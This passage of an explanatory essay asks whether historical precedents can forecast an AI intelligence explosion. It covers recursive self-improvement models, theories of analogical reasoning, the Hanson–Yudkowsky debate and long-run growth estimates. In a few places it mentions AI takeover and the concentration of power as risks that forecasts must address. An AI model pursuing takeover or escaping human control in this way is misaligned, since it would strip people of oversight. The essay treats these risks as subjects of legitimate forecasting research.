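# Can History Predict an Intelligence Explosion? Revolutions, Other Precedents and the Case That None Is Adequate

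## What is being predicted, and what an analogy is asked to do

An intelligence explosion would be a rapidly accelerating rise in the capability of artificial intelligence (AI), driven by AI doing the research that improves AI. None has happened, so people who try to forecast one look for similar past events, such as the Industrial Revolution, the spread of electricity, the conquest of large empires by small forces, and the evolution of human intelligence. They disagree about which of these are similar enough to be useful, and some think none are.

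In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor group AI with electricity and the internet. They expect its large economic and social effects to take decades, because earlier technologies spread slowly. They also compare the present to the start of the Industrial Revolution, when people could usefully have thought about an industrial world but could not have predicted computers. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research underlies much of modern AI, sees nothing comparable in the past. "We've never made things that are smarter than ourselves," he told CNN, as reported in the Tom's Guide article *'We would have been better off never developing it'*.

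Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that disputes of this kind depend mostly on beliefs about history and technological change, and much less on technical knowledge of AI. That describes the two positions above well, but it is less accurate once someone states the claim precisely, because parts of the claim then depend on quantities that AI companies could measure.

### The feedback loop

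The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. In the argument that the philosopher Toby Ord quotes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Good supposes a machine that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Ord adds the step that Good left implicit, that the better machine designs a better one still, and so on. Good also thought that such a machine would be the last invention people ever had to make. The essay *Is This the Singularity?* quotes his condition for this, that the machine be docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

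Good's machine is close to what writers now call a superintelligence, a system that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all cognitive tasks. The current version of the argument starts from a weaker system, which only needs to be good at AI research. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that runs through software alone. A company builds a system that can write code, run experiments and interpret the results about as well as its own staff. It runs many copies, which find better training methods, better data or more efficient ways to run the model, and the company uses these to build a successor. The successor is more capable, or efficient enough that the same chips can run more copies. Its copies then start work on the next system.

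Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day (tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes). They divide this by the half a million or so tokens that a model produces when doing a researcher's tasks for one working day. This gives a workforce equivalent to about 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten, compared with the thousands that leading companies now employ. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's.

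The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement, whether or not growth then accelerates. Mild versions of it are old. Better chips have long powered the software that engineers use to design chips, but people still did most of the work between one generation and the next. In the case that worries Chan and colleagues, AI does a growing share of that work and eventually all of it.

### When growth becomes explosive

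Economists and AI forecasters often model the loop with one equation, which Ord takes as his starting point:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is the capability of the AI systems, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, k sets the overall pace, and r measures how strongly present capability feeds back into further progress. Each doubling of A takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before. When r equals 1, all doublings take equally long and growth is exponential. Below 1 they stretch out. Above 1 they shrink, and they shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite time. On a graph the curve then climbs towards a vertical line at a definite date, a vertical asymptote, which mathematicians call a singularity. If the first doubling takes one year, the equation gives these times:

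| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Ten doublings (about a thousandfold) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 2 years | 75 years |
| 1 | 1 year | 1 year | 10 years |
| 1.5 | 8.5 months | 6 months | 3.3 years |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | just under 2 years |

In the version economists use, r depends on two forces. More capable AI acts like more researchers, and λ (lambda) measures how much extra researchers speed up progress. Ideas also get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and β (beta) measures that drag. The exponent r is 1 + λ − β, so progress accelerates only if λ exceeds β. Chan and colleagues express the same condition as a ratio, λ/β, which must also exceed 1. They average estimates for three subfields of AI research and get 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β. Each doubling would then take about 76% as long as the last. If AI did all the research and no other bottleneck appeared,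 the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about 17 months.

That figure calls for caution. In two of the three subfields, the range of uncertainty extends below 1, where progress fades. The data also come from years in which computing power was growing fast, which probably inflates the estimates, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. A λ of 1.40 is also odd, because it means that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the progress. The standard version that Ord sets out caps λ at 1, because researchers duplicate one another's work. If λ is capped at 1 and β is left unchanged, the exponent falls to 0.99 and the acceleration disappears. This is only a rough check, because λ and β come from the same estimates, but it shows how close the evidence is to the threshold of 1.

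Ord's own contribution is the point that a growth rate can keep rising without leading to an asymptote. If A log A replaces kA^r in the equation and capability starts at 2, it reaches about 7 after one unit of time, about 168 after two, and more than a million after three. Capability eventually outgrows every exponential, but it is finite on every date.

Each circuit of a real loop also takes time, which Ord calls the generation time. Training a new model, for example, can take months. If the generation time cannot fall below some floor, only a limited number of circuits fit into any period. Each adds a finite amount, so no asymptote can occur, however large the gains. An asymptote needs generation times that shrink towards zero fast enough, as in a toy model that Ray Solomonoff published in 1985. In that model, AI researchers double computing speed in two years, then in one year, then in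 six months, and so on, so that speed becomes infinite after four years. Ord thinks a floor is much more likely. He finds it plausible that growth would speed up, settle into a faster exponential and finally level off.

None of this makes the process slow. Ord points out that a steady tenfold speed-up, with no change in the shape of the curve, would produce a decade of progress every year. An explosion also doesn't need a discontinuity, meaning a sudden advance equal to many years of progress on the earlier trend. *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, forecasts progress that is continuous but very steep.

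Past acceleration does not establish the later shape of the curve. Fisher and Severini recount that the American historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the doubling of coal extraction in the 1900s and predicted that technological progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. The coal figures showed doublings, which do not imply a vertical line.

In September 2026, Chan and colleagues called for preparation for an intelligence explosion to be an urgent priority at the highest levels of government. The paper's 22 authors include Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They expect AI to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. But they call the evidence for an explosion preliminary and mixed, and judge that productivity gains so far fall short of the threshold for one. Smith (2026), in *Does it really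 matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, summarises the case made by informed sceptics, who argue that AI still automates only short stretches of research and that each further unit of progress is harder to achieve than the last.

### Six questions in one forecast

A forecast of an intelligence explosion involves at least six questions: whether it happens, when, how fast capability rises, who gains power from it, how society responds, and whether anyone can reverse the outcome. A past case can be good evidence on one of these questions and worthless on another.

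Slow adoption is the clearest example. Narayanan and Kapoor separate the invention of AI methods from the building of products and from their adoption, and they expect each to move at its own pace. Diffusion, the spread of a technology through an economy after its invention, has often been slow, though Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, describes a long-running debate about how quickly technologies such as steam power took effect. This is much more relevant to how society responds than to whether the explosion happens, because the loop would run inside the companies that build AI. The AI Futures Project makes this argument in reply, saying that those companies face little regulation, are skilled at using AI and already put their newest models to work. A hospital that waits twenty years to buy the product would not slow them down. Chan and colleagues also allow for the reverse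 case, in which even superhuman systems might not speed up technology much if experiments and supply chains still took their usual time.

Analogies may be least useful for predicting when an intelligence explosion will begin. The AI Futures Project expects the self-improvement loop to begin within two to ten years, based on its own models of AI progress. A past revolution can indicate how long revolutions last once they begin, but hardly the year the next one will start.

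The question of power is itself two questions, because power could pass to the AI systems or to the people who control them. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) list AI takeover and the concentration of power as separate challenges in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Records of economic growth are little help with either, while revolutions and conquests at least involve changes in who holds power.

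Hinton says "you don't get a second chance" if AI takes over, according to Common Dreams' *Godfather of AI Denounces Trump as a 'Corrupt, Senile Felon'*. Yet he uses a precedent when discussing how society should respond. Tom's Guide reports that he cites thalidomide, a 1950s drug that caused severe birth defects, to argue that companies should have to show a product is safe before they release it. These positions are consistent because people can learn about regulation from a drug scandal, even though it offers no lessons about living alongside a superior intelligence.

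*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) assigns a different precedent to each aspect of AI: nuclear technology for risk, the Industrial Revolution for economic transformation, and the last fifty years of computing for continuity. This division is sensible, though each pairing still needs its own argument.

### Four jobs for an analogy

An analogy uses a known case, the source, to draw conclusions about an unknown one, the target. A disanalogy is a difference between the two that affects the conclusion. For example, steam engines did not design better steam engines, which matters a great deal to someone asking whether progress will speed up further progress. They also burned coal, unlike AI models, but this hardly matters to someone asking how long factories took to reorganise. The other requirements for an informative comparison depend partly on which of four purposes it serves.

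The least demanding use of an analogy is to prove that something is possible. One past case is enough, whatever its peculiarities. Miller's *Precedents for the Unprecedented* uses past cases this way, pairing each of thirteen ways superintelligence could go wrong with events in which a similar pattern caused serious harm. These cases rebut the charge that the worries are pure fantasy. They don't show how often the pattern fails to appear, because Miller chose cases in which it appeared.

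Supplying a base rate is much harder. A base rate is how often an outcome occurred in a reference class, the set of past cases that the forecaster considers similar. The outside view is a forecast from the record of such cases, as when a city planning a metro line looks up what earlier lines cost. The inside view is a forecast from a model of the particular case's causes, as when the city adds up the cost of the tunnels, stations and trains in its own plan. There are plenty of past metro lines to count but no past intelligence explosions, so forecasters widen the class, perhaps to all new technologies, or to growth modes, the long periods (such as the farming and industrial eras) in which the world economy doubled at a roughly steady interval. New technologies are a huge and mixed class, while there are only a handful of growth modes. A selection effect can distort either class when only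 the successes or the survivable events can be observed.

Geo.tv's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang slams 'AI godfather' over warning* (2026) reports that in October 2026 Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's figure of a 10% or greater risk of catastrophe as unscientific. Hinton answered that nobody could accurately calculate the risk of a technology that has never existed. If Hinton is right, both his figure and Huang's view that there is virtually no chance of AI causing human extinction by 2030 are judgements rather than base rates.

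An analogy can also suggest a mechanism. Ord borrowed the term "generation time" from the study of population growth, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions. In each, the time taken to complete one loop governs how explosive the growth can be, and he applies this causal relationship to AI. He does not claim that AI will spread as often or as far as a virus. A mechanism borrowed this way can be informative even if it comes from a single case that looks nothing like AI, provided the same causes operate in both.

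The last use of an analogy is to prompt questions. Makrehchi's comparison with nuclear technology is based on harms that are global and irreversible, and it should lead a reader to ask whether harms from AI would be too. The answer has to come from evidence about AI. An analogy used only in this way needs little resemblance to its target, and a forecaster can drop it without loss once the question has been raised.

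## What makes an analogy informative

A forecaster who predicts from an analogy needs a reason to expect the target to turn out as the source did. The obvious reason is that the two are alike, and the simplest theories of analogy measure only how alike they are. The nineteenth-century philosopher John Stuart Mill thought that if two things agree in nine of their ten known properties, there is a 90% chance that they agree in any other property.

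The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains why an analogy can't be judged by the fraction of properties two things share. There is no settled way to count properties, so the fraction depends on how someone draws up the list. The list is also never a random sample, because people who like a comparison look for similarities and their critics look for differences. For example, someone who expects AI to spread slowly could list many ways it resembles electricity, and an opponent could list many differences.

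Many similarities are irrelevant. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but nobody concludes that lines of the same length do, even though "the same colour as" and "the same length as" have the same logical properties.

### Links between features

The British philosopher Mary Hesse offered a more careful method in 1966. She set out each comparison in two columns, one for the source and one for the target. The positive analogy consists of the properties both are known to share, and the negative analogy consists of the known differences. The neutral analogy is everything true of the source that may or may not be true of the target, and every prediction comes from it. If the source is the Industrial Revolution and the target is an intelligence explosion, the positive analogy includes machines taking over work people used to do. The negative analogy includes the ease of copying, since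 workers had to build each steam engine but a company can copy software. Whether most workers will again wait decades for the benefits belongs to the neutral analogy.

Hesse then required three things of a good argument. The two cases must have some observable likeness. The predicted feature must be causally connected to the shared features in the source. And the target must not lack any essential property or cause of the source. She illustrated the third requirement with the old theory that heat is a fluid. Being conserved is an essential property of fluids, but physicists found that heat can turn into work, so Hesse considered the analogy unacceptable.

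This is too strict, because what counts as essential depends on the conclusion. Heat behaves as if it were conserved inside a metal bar that does no work, so the fluid analogy still predicts how the heat spreads, but it gives the wrong answer about a steam engine, which turns some of its heat into work.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes a good analogy that had no known causal connection behind it. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin listed twelve properties that lightning shares with electricity made in a laboratory, including its colour, crooked path and sulphurous smell. Pointed metal attracts laboratory electricity, so he guessed that it would attract lightning too, and he called for an experiment. Franklin could test his guess, but nobody can run a trial intelligence explosion, so a forecaster needs a causal connection much more than Franklin did.

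The psychologist Dedre Gentner drops the demand for visible likeness altogether. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds between different elements, whether or not the elements are alike. One of the examples in Gentner and Smith (2012), *Analogical Reasoning*, is an electric circuit and a plumbing system. Water and electric charge have little in common, but the relations match:

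voltage difference = current × resistance

pressure difference = rate of flow × a constant for the pipe

Gentner's structure-mapping theory gives more weight to shared relations than to shared features, and most weight to relations that belong to a connected system. On this view, a nuclear chain reaction is a better analogy for an intelligence explosion than an early chess computer is, even though the chess computer shares more features with modern AI, such as chips and code. In the chain reaction, each split atom releases neutrons that split more atoms, much as each AI system would help to build the next.

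An analogy whose relations match more closely can still lead to the wrong conclusion. The astrobiologist Christopher McKay noted that microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is frozen, so it matches Antarctica better than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago. But cold makes life harder, so the warmer planet was more likely to support it. A forecaster therefore has to ask whether each factor makes the outcome more or less likely. Chain reactions end when the fuel runs out or flies apart, so someone who uses one as a model for a feedback loop in AI research should also ask whether anything could end that loop, as the growing difficulty of finding new ideas might.

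### What would break the link

The philosopher Paul Bartha gives more weight to how features are connected than to the list of similarities. His first condition is that, in the source, the features shared with the target must be clearly linked to the feature being predicted, whether by a cause, a mathematical proof or a strong statistical pattern. His second condition is that the same kind of link could hold in the target. A known difference rules this out if it removes something the link depends on, but other differences don't matter.

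Geometry gives a clear example. Of all rectangles with a given perimeter, the square has the largest area. Bartha asks whether, by analogy, the cube has the largest volume of all boxes with a given surface area. Boxes and rectangles differ in many ways, but counting the differences won't settle whether the analogy holds. It helps to look at why the square has the largest area. Making two unequal sides of a rectangle equal, while keeping the perimeter fixed, always increases the area. Similarly, making two unequal edges of a box equal, while keeping the surface area fixed, increases the volume. The extra dimension is a big difference, but it doesn't change the link between equal sides and greater size.

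A forecaster can treat the slow spread of past technologies in the same way. If those technologies spread slowly because buyers had to reorganise their work, reorganisation is the link. In that case, the AI Futures Project's reply about AI companies identifies a critical difference, because a company that uses its own model has little reorganising to do.

John Norton, a philosopher of science, thinks that even this is too general. In *The Material Theory of Induction* he argues that every formal rule for judging analogies allows bad inferences, and that each attempt to repair the rule leaves new gaps for intuition to fill. In his view, an inference from one case to another is justified by a particular fact about both, which he calls the fact of analogy, and the way to strengthen the inference is to investigate that fact.

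Engineers use the Reynolds analogy to estimate heat transfer, which is hard to measure, from friction, which is easy to measure. A hot gas flowing through a cooler tube loses momentum to the walls through friction, and it also loses heat to them. If the two losses come from the same mechanism, then f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. Engineers measured both sides of the equation to find out when to trust it. It is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, but it fails for liquids in turbulent flow and whenever the flow is smooth.

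An intelligence explosion depends mostly on whether λ, the effect of extra research, exceeds β, the drag from ideas getting harder to find. A forecaster who borrows the mathematics of epidemics or chain reactions assumes an answer, but Norton would advise measuring it.

Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, accepts that no universal rule exists but objects that Norton's account covers too few cases. The account works when there is independent evidence for the shared fact, but often the shared fact is what researchers are trying to discover. Nineteenth-century physicists suspected that the lines in the spectrum of hydrogen might behave like the tones of a tuning fork, so they looked for whole-number ratios between the frequencies. The idea was worth testing even though they had no evidence for it apart from the analogy and it turned out to be wrong.

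Bartha and Norton are partly describing different things an analogy can do. An analogy that meets Bartha's two conditions shows that an idea deserves investigation, which is all he claims for it. A forecaster who wants to say that an intelligence explosion is 10% or 60% likely needs something closer to the fact Norton requires.

### Mountains and seas on the Moon

The Earth and the Moon show how two inferences from the same source can differ in quality. In 1610 Galileo watched through his telescope as sunlight advanced across the Moon. Points of light appeared in the dark region ahead of the sunlight, grew, and then joined it. The same happens at dawn on Earth, where the sun reaches the mountain tops while the plains are still dark, so Galileo concluded that the Moon has mountains.

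He could even work out their height. A ray of sunlight that just grazes the Moon at the edge of the lit region carries on in a straight line until it hits the peak. The ray forms a right-angled triangle with two lines from the Moon's centre, one to the grazing point and one to the peak. If R is the Moon's radius and d is the distance from the edge to the peak, the height is

h = √(R² + d²) − R

Galileo saw peaks light up when d was about a tenth of R, which makes h about half a percent of R, or a few miles. His own figure for the tallest mountain was four miles, which Norton says compares well with modern estimates.

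The Moon has large depressions that look like sea basins but hold no water. Someone might wrongly conclude that they do, because similar basins on Earth hold water.

Any measure of the overall similarity between the Earth and the Moon gives these two inferences the same score, because they have the same source and target. A causal connection in the source doesn't distinguish them either, since low ground on Earth does collect water. They differ in what each connection depends on. Mountains catch the light early wherever straight rays fall on an uneven, solid surface, regardless of air, water or temperature. Norton remarks that Galileo could have used a person's head turning towards a lantern, with the tip of the nose lit before the rest of it. A basin becomes a sea only where there is water to fill it and the pressure and temperature keep that water liquid, and the Moon does not meet those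 conditions.

In 1610, however, nobody knew that. An astronomer who applied Bartha's second condition would have found no known difference that ruled out lunar seas, and could fairly have called them plausible. But he would have had no evidence that the Moon met the conditions for liquid water. Galileo did have evidence for the mountains, because he had watched the patterns of light and dark change as shadows do. His inference was still risky, because he suspected that a dense layer of some substance surrounded the Moon, and he had to assume that it wasn't bending the light enough to create false peaks.

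A lack of known obstacles is therefore weak evidence when people know little about the target. How much this matters depends on how strong the conclusion is. In 1785 the Scottish philosopher Thomas Reid argued that it was "not unreasonable" to think the other planets had inhabitants, since they resemble the Earth in orbiting the sun and turning on an axis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the logician Susan Stebbing found this acceptable because Reid claimed so little, while Mill seems to have rejected it because people knew so little about the planets. People know no more about superintelligence now than they knew about the planets then. It can still be reasonable to claim that AI might one day improve itself very quickly, but not that it will take four years to do so.

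### Surface analogies and deep causes

In 2008 Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who shared a blog, argued about whether this ignorance rules out all historical comparison. Hanson, an economist, had used past accelerations in world economic growth to estimate what the next one might look like if AI caused it. Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk, objected to the method.

Yudkowsky distrusts what he calls surface analogies and prefers to ask how a thing works inside before asking what it resembles. A computer chip's designers can prove that its transistors carry out addition, and the chip would still add if nobody had ever made an abacus. He thinks the outside view, which predicts from the record of past cases, is reliable when the new case comes from the same causal process, as when someone predicts when they will finish this year's Christmas shopping from when they finished in earlier years.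 He ranks it below a precise causal model, such as an aerospace engineer has, but above a vague causal story. For a strange new phenomenon with different underlying causes, he thinks no reliable outside view exists.

He thought any one of four changes would prevent anyone from calculating an AI economy's doubling time from those of earlier economies. AI could redesign every part of itself, including the part that does the redesigning. It could also think at the speed of transistors and manufacture things molecule by molecule. Finally, one mind could build another with motives of its choosing.

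In *Abstraction, Not Analogy* Hanson replied that every useful comparison ignores most details, and that the purpose decides which ones can go. In his example, calculating the energy of a hammer's blow requires its length, the mass of its head and the energy it loses in recoil. Working out the cost of carrying it requires its volume and mass, and judging it as wall art requires its texture and colour. A mask with similar texture and colour is therefore very like the hammer for a decorator but nothing like it for a carpenter. On this view no feature is "surface" or "deep" in itself. Hanson wrote that abstractions "let us usefully compare things that are different", and he thought that the study of innovation and growth supplied the right ones for AI.

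Hanson agreed that cases are harder to compare the more they differ, but he saw no point at which comparison suddenly becomes useless. He also denied that self-improvement was a new cause, arguing that economies have always improved their means of improvement and that better AI would continue that process.

Hanson is right that there is no sharp line between informative and uninformative analogies. Circuits and pipes work by different physical processes, yet engineers can learn about one from the other. One of Yudkowsky's examples also looks weaker now than when he gave it. In 2008 he mocked people who expected a network of simulated neurons to become intelligent because the brain is a network of neurons. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks. Their resemblance to the brain was not enough to make them work, since earthworms have neurons too, as Yudkowsky pointed out, and the systems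 also needed enormous amounts of data and computing power. But the resemblance suggested a productive line of research before anyone could explain why it would succeed.

Yudkowsky has the better case when the prediction is a number. A doubling time results from particular causes, and when those causes change there is no reason for it to stay the same. Hanson's standard, that an abstraction should suit its purpose, is correct but hard to apply to an event that nobody has seen. People can easily tell which properties of a hammer affect its blow because they have used hammers. *Abstraction, Not Analogy* states that growth studies capture what matters about AI but offers no test of this. With only a few past cases, a determined person can nearly always find an abstraction that covers them all.

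Yudkowsky and Hanson still disagree about whether AI would change the way growth works or only its speed. In the equation dA/dt = kA^r, a change in the way growth works is a rise in r, and a change in speed is a rise in k. Earlier speed-ups are some guide to how far k could rise, but if r was lower in every past case, they can't show what shape the curve would take. Thinking at transistor speed looks mainly like a change in k, whereas an AI that takes over its own research could raise r. Yudkowsky's list mixes the two, so it proves less than he claimed. Hanson's point that economies have always improved themselves does not show that r would stay the same once people no longer do the research.

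### The reference class problem

Hanson's method, like any forecast from a base rate, also faces the difficulty that one event belongs to many reference classes, which can have very different base rates.

Suppose a city is planning a metro line that runs under a river. In this invented example, 45% of the country's last 200 rail projects went over budget, as did 75% of the 12 that tunnelled under rivers. The city's contractor has built four lines, all within budget. The new line belongs to all three classes, and the statistics don't determine whether its risk of going over budget is 45%, 75% or close to zero.

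Narrow classes contain few cases, so choosing the narrowest one doesn't solve the problem. A contractor who goes over budget half the time would still finish four lines in a row within budget one time in sixteen. If the class is narrowed far enough, it contains only the new line and has no record.

An intelligence explosion can be classed as a new technology, a possible new growth mode, an attempt to automate a kind of work, or an event that enthusiasts have predicted for decades. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI with earlier technologies and expect slow change. Hanson compared it with the arrival of farming and industry and expected a sudden acceleration. Much of their disagreement comes from the choice of class, before any evidence about AI is considered.

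People can choose the right class when they know what determines the outcome. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a used-car buyer cares only about year, make, mileage, condition, colour and accident history. Two cars that match on all six are worth the same to that buyer, so the matching cars form the right class, even if they differ in other ways.

Researchers rarely have such a complete list. In 1934 the pharmacologist Otto Schaumann saw that a new compound, meperidine, made the tails of mice curve into an S, an effect known until then only from morphine. He guessed that it might share morphine's other effects. He did not know every factor that could matter, but tests on rats, rabbits, dogs and finally people showed that it relieved pain. Each test was another check on his guess. A forecaster of an intelligence explosion has no such series of tests, though measurements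 of how much AI already speeds up AI research may come to serve a similar purpose.

Until then, the forecaster can at least choose the reference classes before looking up their base rates, and report the results for several. The choice of class matters little if the results roughly agree, but it mostly determines the forecast if they range from 1% to 50%.

Adding cases helps only if they are independent. Ten technologies that spread through the same countries in the same decades shared banks, laws, wars and recessions, so they provide less evidence than ten unrelated cases would.

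### A checklist

These arguments suggest five questions to ask of any historical comparison. The answers do not add up to a score, because a comparison that lacks a relevant mechanism is no more informative when there are fifty like it.

1. Which of the six questions in a forecast does the comparison answer?
2. What mechanism produced the outcome in the source case, and is there evidence that it operates in the target?
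3. Which differences would break that mechanism? Where little is known about the target, the conclusion should be weaker.
4. How many independent cases are there?
5. How did someone select the cases, and did they look for ones where the mechanism was present but the outcome did not follow?

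## Records of long-run economic growth

The broadest historical comparison for an intelligence explosion uses gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year. On one set of estimates, it doubled about every 224,000 years while people lived by hunting and gathering, and about every 900 years once most of them farmed. It last doubled between 2000 and 2019. Some researchers see two or three sudden jumps in this record, and others see one long acceleration. If either pattern continued, growth would become far faster than any in the record.

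### Estimating the output of 5000 BC

Nobody measured world output in ancient times, so economists multiply an estimate of population by an estimate of income per person. De Long (1998), in *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.*, took his population figures from the economist Michael Kremer. They start with 125,000 people in one million BC and rise to 4 million in 10,000 BC, 170 million in the year 1 and 6 billion when he wrote. Most other authors give similar numbers, but De Long warned that this does not show the numbers are correct. The agreement is weak evidence because later authors copied or adjusted earlier figures, as Roodman (2020) explains in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*.

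Income is harder to estimate. For the years since 1820, De Long used Angus Maddison's estimates. Between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War, each extra percentage point of annual population growth went with about $1,165 more income per person. De Long assumed that the same relationship held in earlier ages, when people used most gains in production to raise more children, and calculated income from population growth. His income figures before 1820 therefore depend on his population figures. Maddison later estimated that world income per person fell from $467 to $453 between the years 1 and 1000, while De Long's method gives a rise from $404 to $494.

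De Long multiplied growth since 1800 by four, to allow for goods that did not exist before then, and admitted the factor was somewhat arbitrary. Without this adjustment, his estimate of world output in the year 1 rises from $18.5 billion to $69 billion in 1990 dollars.

Roodman uses error ranges from a climate-modelling database, which are 1% either way for the year 2000, 25% for 1700, 75% for the year 1 and 100% for 10,000 BC. Population estimates for earlier dates are even less reliable. Robin Hanson took an estimate of half a million people for about 750,000 BC from a 1984 paper, but Roodman got 9.65 million by multiplying that paper's own figures for inhabited area and population density. DeLong (2026), in the graduate course notes *WEEK 2*, still introduces the long-run figures as "extremely rough numbers, guesstimates, and guesses".

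Some conclusions hold despite errors of this size. If there were 10,000 people two million years ago and 4 million in 10,000 BC, the population doubled every 230,000 years on average. Kremer's figures start later, with a larger population, and give about 200,000 years. But a handful of figures spread over a million years can't show whether growth was steady or came in bursts between collapses, and the argument over jumps and acceleration depends on which it was.

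### Hanson's growth modes

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, Hanson (1998) started from De Long's series, replaced the oldest population figures and had 54 data points. He then looked for a combination of a few exponential curves, each with a fixed doubling time, that would reproduce the data. His preferred formula combines three curves, includes a parameter for how abrupt each transition is, and fits the data with an average error of 1.7%. In this formula, farming takes over abruptly, which makes sense because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry takes over gradually.

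Hanson also considered an earlier mode, the growth of the largest animal brains over the past 550 million years. The table gives the doubling times he found and the speed-up each implies.

| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 246 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144 times |

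Hanson predicted the next mode by assuming that its speed-up would be similar to one of these. The industrial doubling time of 6.3 years is about 2,300 days. Dividing this by 246, 152 and 144 gives 9, 15 and 16 days, respectively. Hanson called this "a remarkably precise estimate of an amazingly fast growth rate".

The estimate of the next doubling time is not as precise as it looks. Leaving out the farming transition still gives 16 days, and leaving out the industrial one still gives 9, but two or three numbers can easily be close together by luck. If each speed-up is a random draw from the same distribution, as Hanson assumed, and that distribution is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then all three speed-ups together give a usual 95% range of 3 days to 8 weeks. Without the speed-up for brains, which did not involve an economy, the range runs from about 50 minutes to 12 years, and a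 12-year doubling time would be slower than that of the industrial mode.

The starting figure of 6.3 years is also doubtful, because the world economy has never doubled that quickly. It is the doubling time that Hanson's formula predicts once the industrial mode has fully taken over. In the formula, industry becomes the larger contributor in 2020, when growth should be halfway between the farming and industrial rates, or roughly 5.5% a year. In Roodman's series, the world economy grew by about 3.7% a year between 2000 and 2019. De Long's allowance for new goods would add less than one percentage point to that rate.

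The next table repeats the calculation with other starting figures. The second row uses the rounded numbers from Hanson's 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, *Economics Of The Singularity*. The third uses the doubling between 2000 and 2019. The last uses Hanson's other model, a plain sum of four exponential curves, which splits industrialisation into two smaller steps.

| Industrial doubling time | Next doubling time, from the farming jump alone | Next doubling time, from the industrial jump alone |
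|---|---|---|
| 6.3 years (preferred model) | 9 days | 16 days |
| 15 years (rounded) | 3 weeks | 3 months |
| 19 years (2000–2019) | 4 weeks | 5 months |
| 15 years (four curves) | 3 weeks | 1 year or 4 years |

The four-curve model fits the data almost as well as the preferred one, with an average error of 1.8%, so a forecaster can't tell from the data whether to expect a doubling time of nine days or four years. When Hanson fitted both models to the data up to 1900, the four-curve model predicted 35-fold growth in output by 2000 and the preferred model predicted 22-fold, compared with actual growth of 37-fold.

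Hanson suggested that a new growth mode could be spotted before it takes over, because it should already exist in some small part of the economy, growing at its own fast rate. The number of scientific journals, for instance, has doubled every 15 years since about 1750, when the world economy took about a century to double. For a similar sign of the next mode, he pointed to computer hardware, which had doubled every one or two years for decades. That is extremely fast for an economy, but much slower than the two-week doubling time his preferred model predicts.

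The date of the next transition is even less certain. World output doubled about nine times under hunting and nearly eight times under farming. If the industrial mode had lasted for as many doublings as either, the next mode would have arrived by 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as brain growth did, the next mode will arrive in 2072. Hanson wrote in the December 2000 version of *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* that the record "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, with a doubling time measured in days.

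### Growth that rises with population

Hanson explains the jumps only loosely, suggesting that a new mode may need an economy of a certain size or density before it can start. Kremer published a more definite theory in 1993 that doesn't require jumps. A larger population produces more ideas, and everyone can use each idea once somebody has had it. Before industry, better technology mostly increased the population and left people about as poor as before. The larger population then had more ideas, which led to further population growth. If the flow of ideas is proportional to population, then so is the growth rate, and a population ten times as large has ten times the growth rate.

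De Long's population table fits this idea over the whole period from 10,000 BC to 1950, but less well over shorter periods within it. Population grew by about 0.06% a year between 5000 and 1000 BC, but by only about 0.04% a year between AD 1 and 1000, when there were many times more people.

Roodman, who was then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, applied the same idea to world output. At its core his model has the equation

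growth rate = s × Y^B

where Y is world output and s sets the pace. The exponent B measures how strongly the size of the economy affects its growth rate, and it equals r − 1 in the growth equation for AI capability. If B is 0, growth is exponential. If B is 1, growth is proportional to size, as in Kremer's theory, and two of Kremer's own estimates for population were 1.03 and 1.22. Roodman's preferred estimate for output since 10,000 BC is 0.55, which means that an economy ten times as large grows about three and a half times as fast.

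He also added depreciation and random shocks. In his model, an epidemic that delays an invention affects every later century, because a smaller economy grows more slowly. Most observations since 10,000 BC fall close to the middle of the range that the fitted model predicts. The exceptions follow a pattern, with growth faster than predicted during the Industrial Revolution and slower than predicted since 1960.

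Roodman's result changes little if the ancient figures are all too high or all too low. When he lowered them all in proportion to their uncertainty, B fell to 0.49, and when he raised them all, it rose to 0.62. This test doesn't rule out errors that go in different directions at different dates, which could make a series of jumps look like a smooth curve, or the reverse.

### Infinity in finite time

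Like an r above 1, any B above 0 leads to infinity on a definite date. If shocks and depreciation are left out, the time remaining is

time left = 1 / (B × current growth rate)

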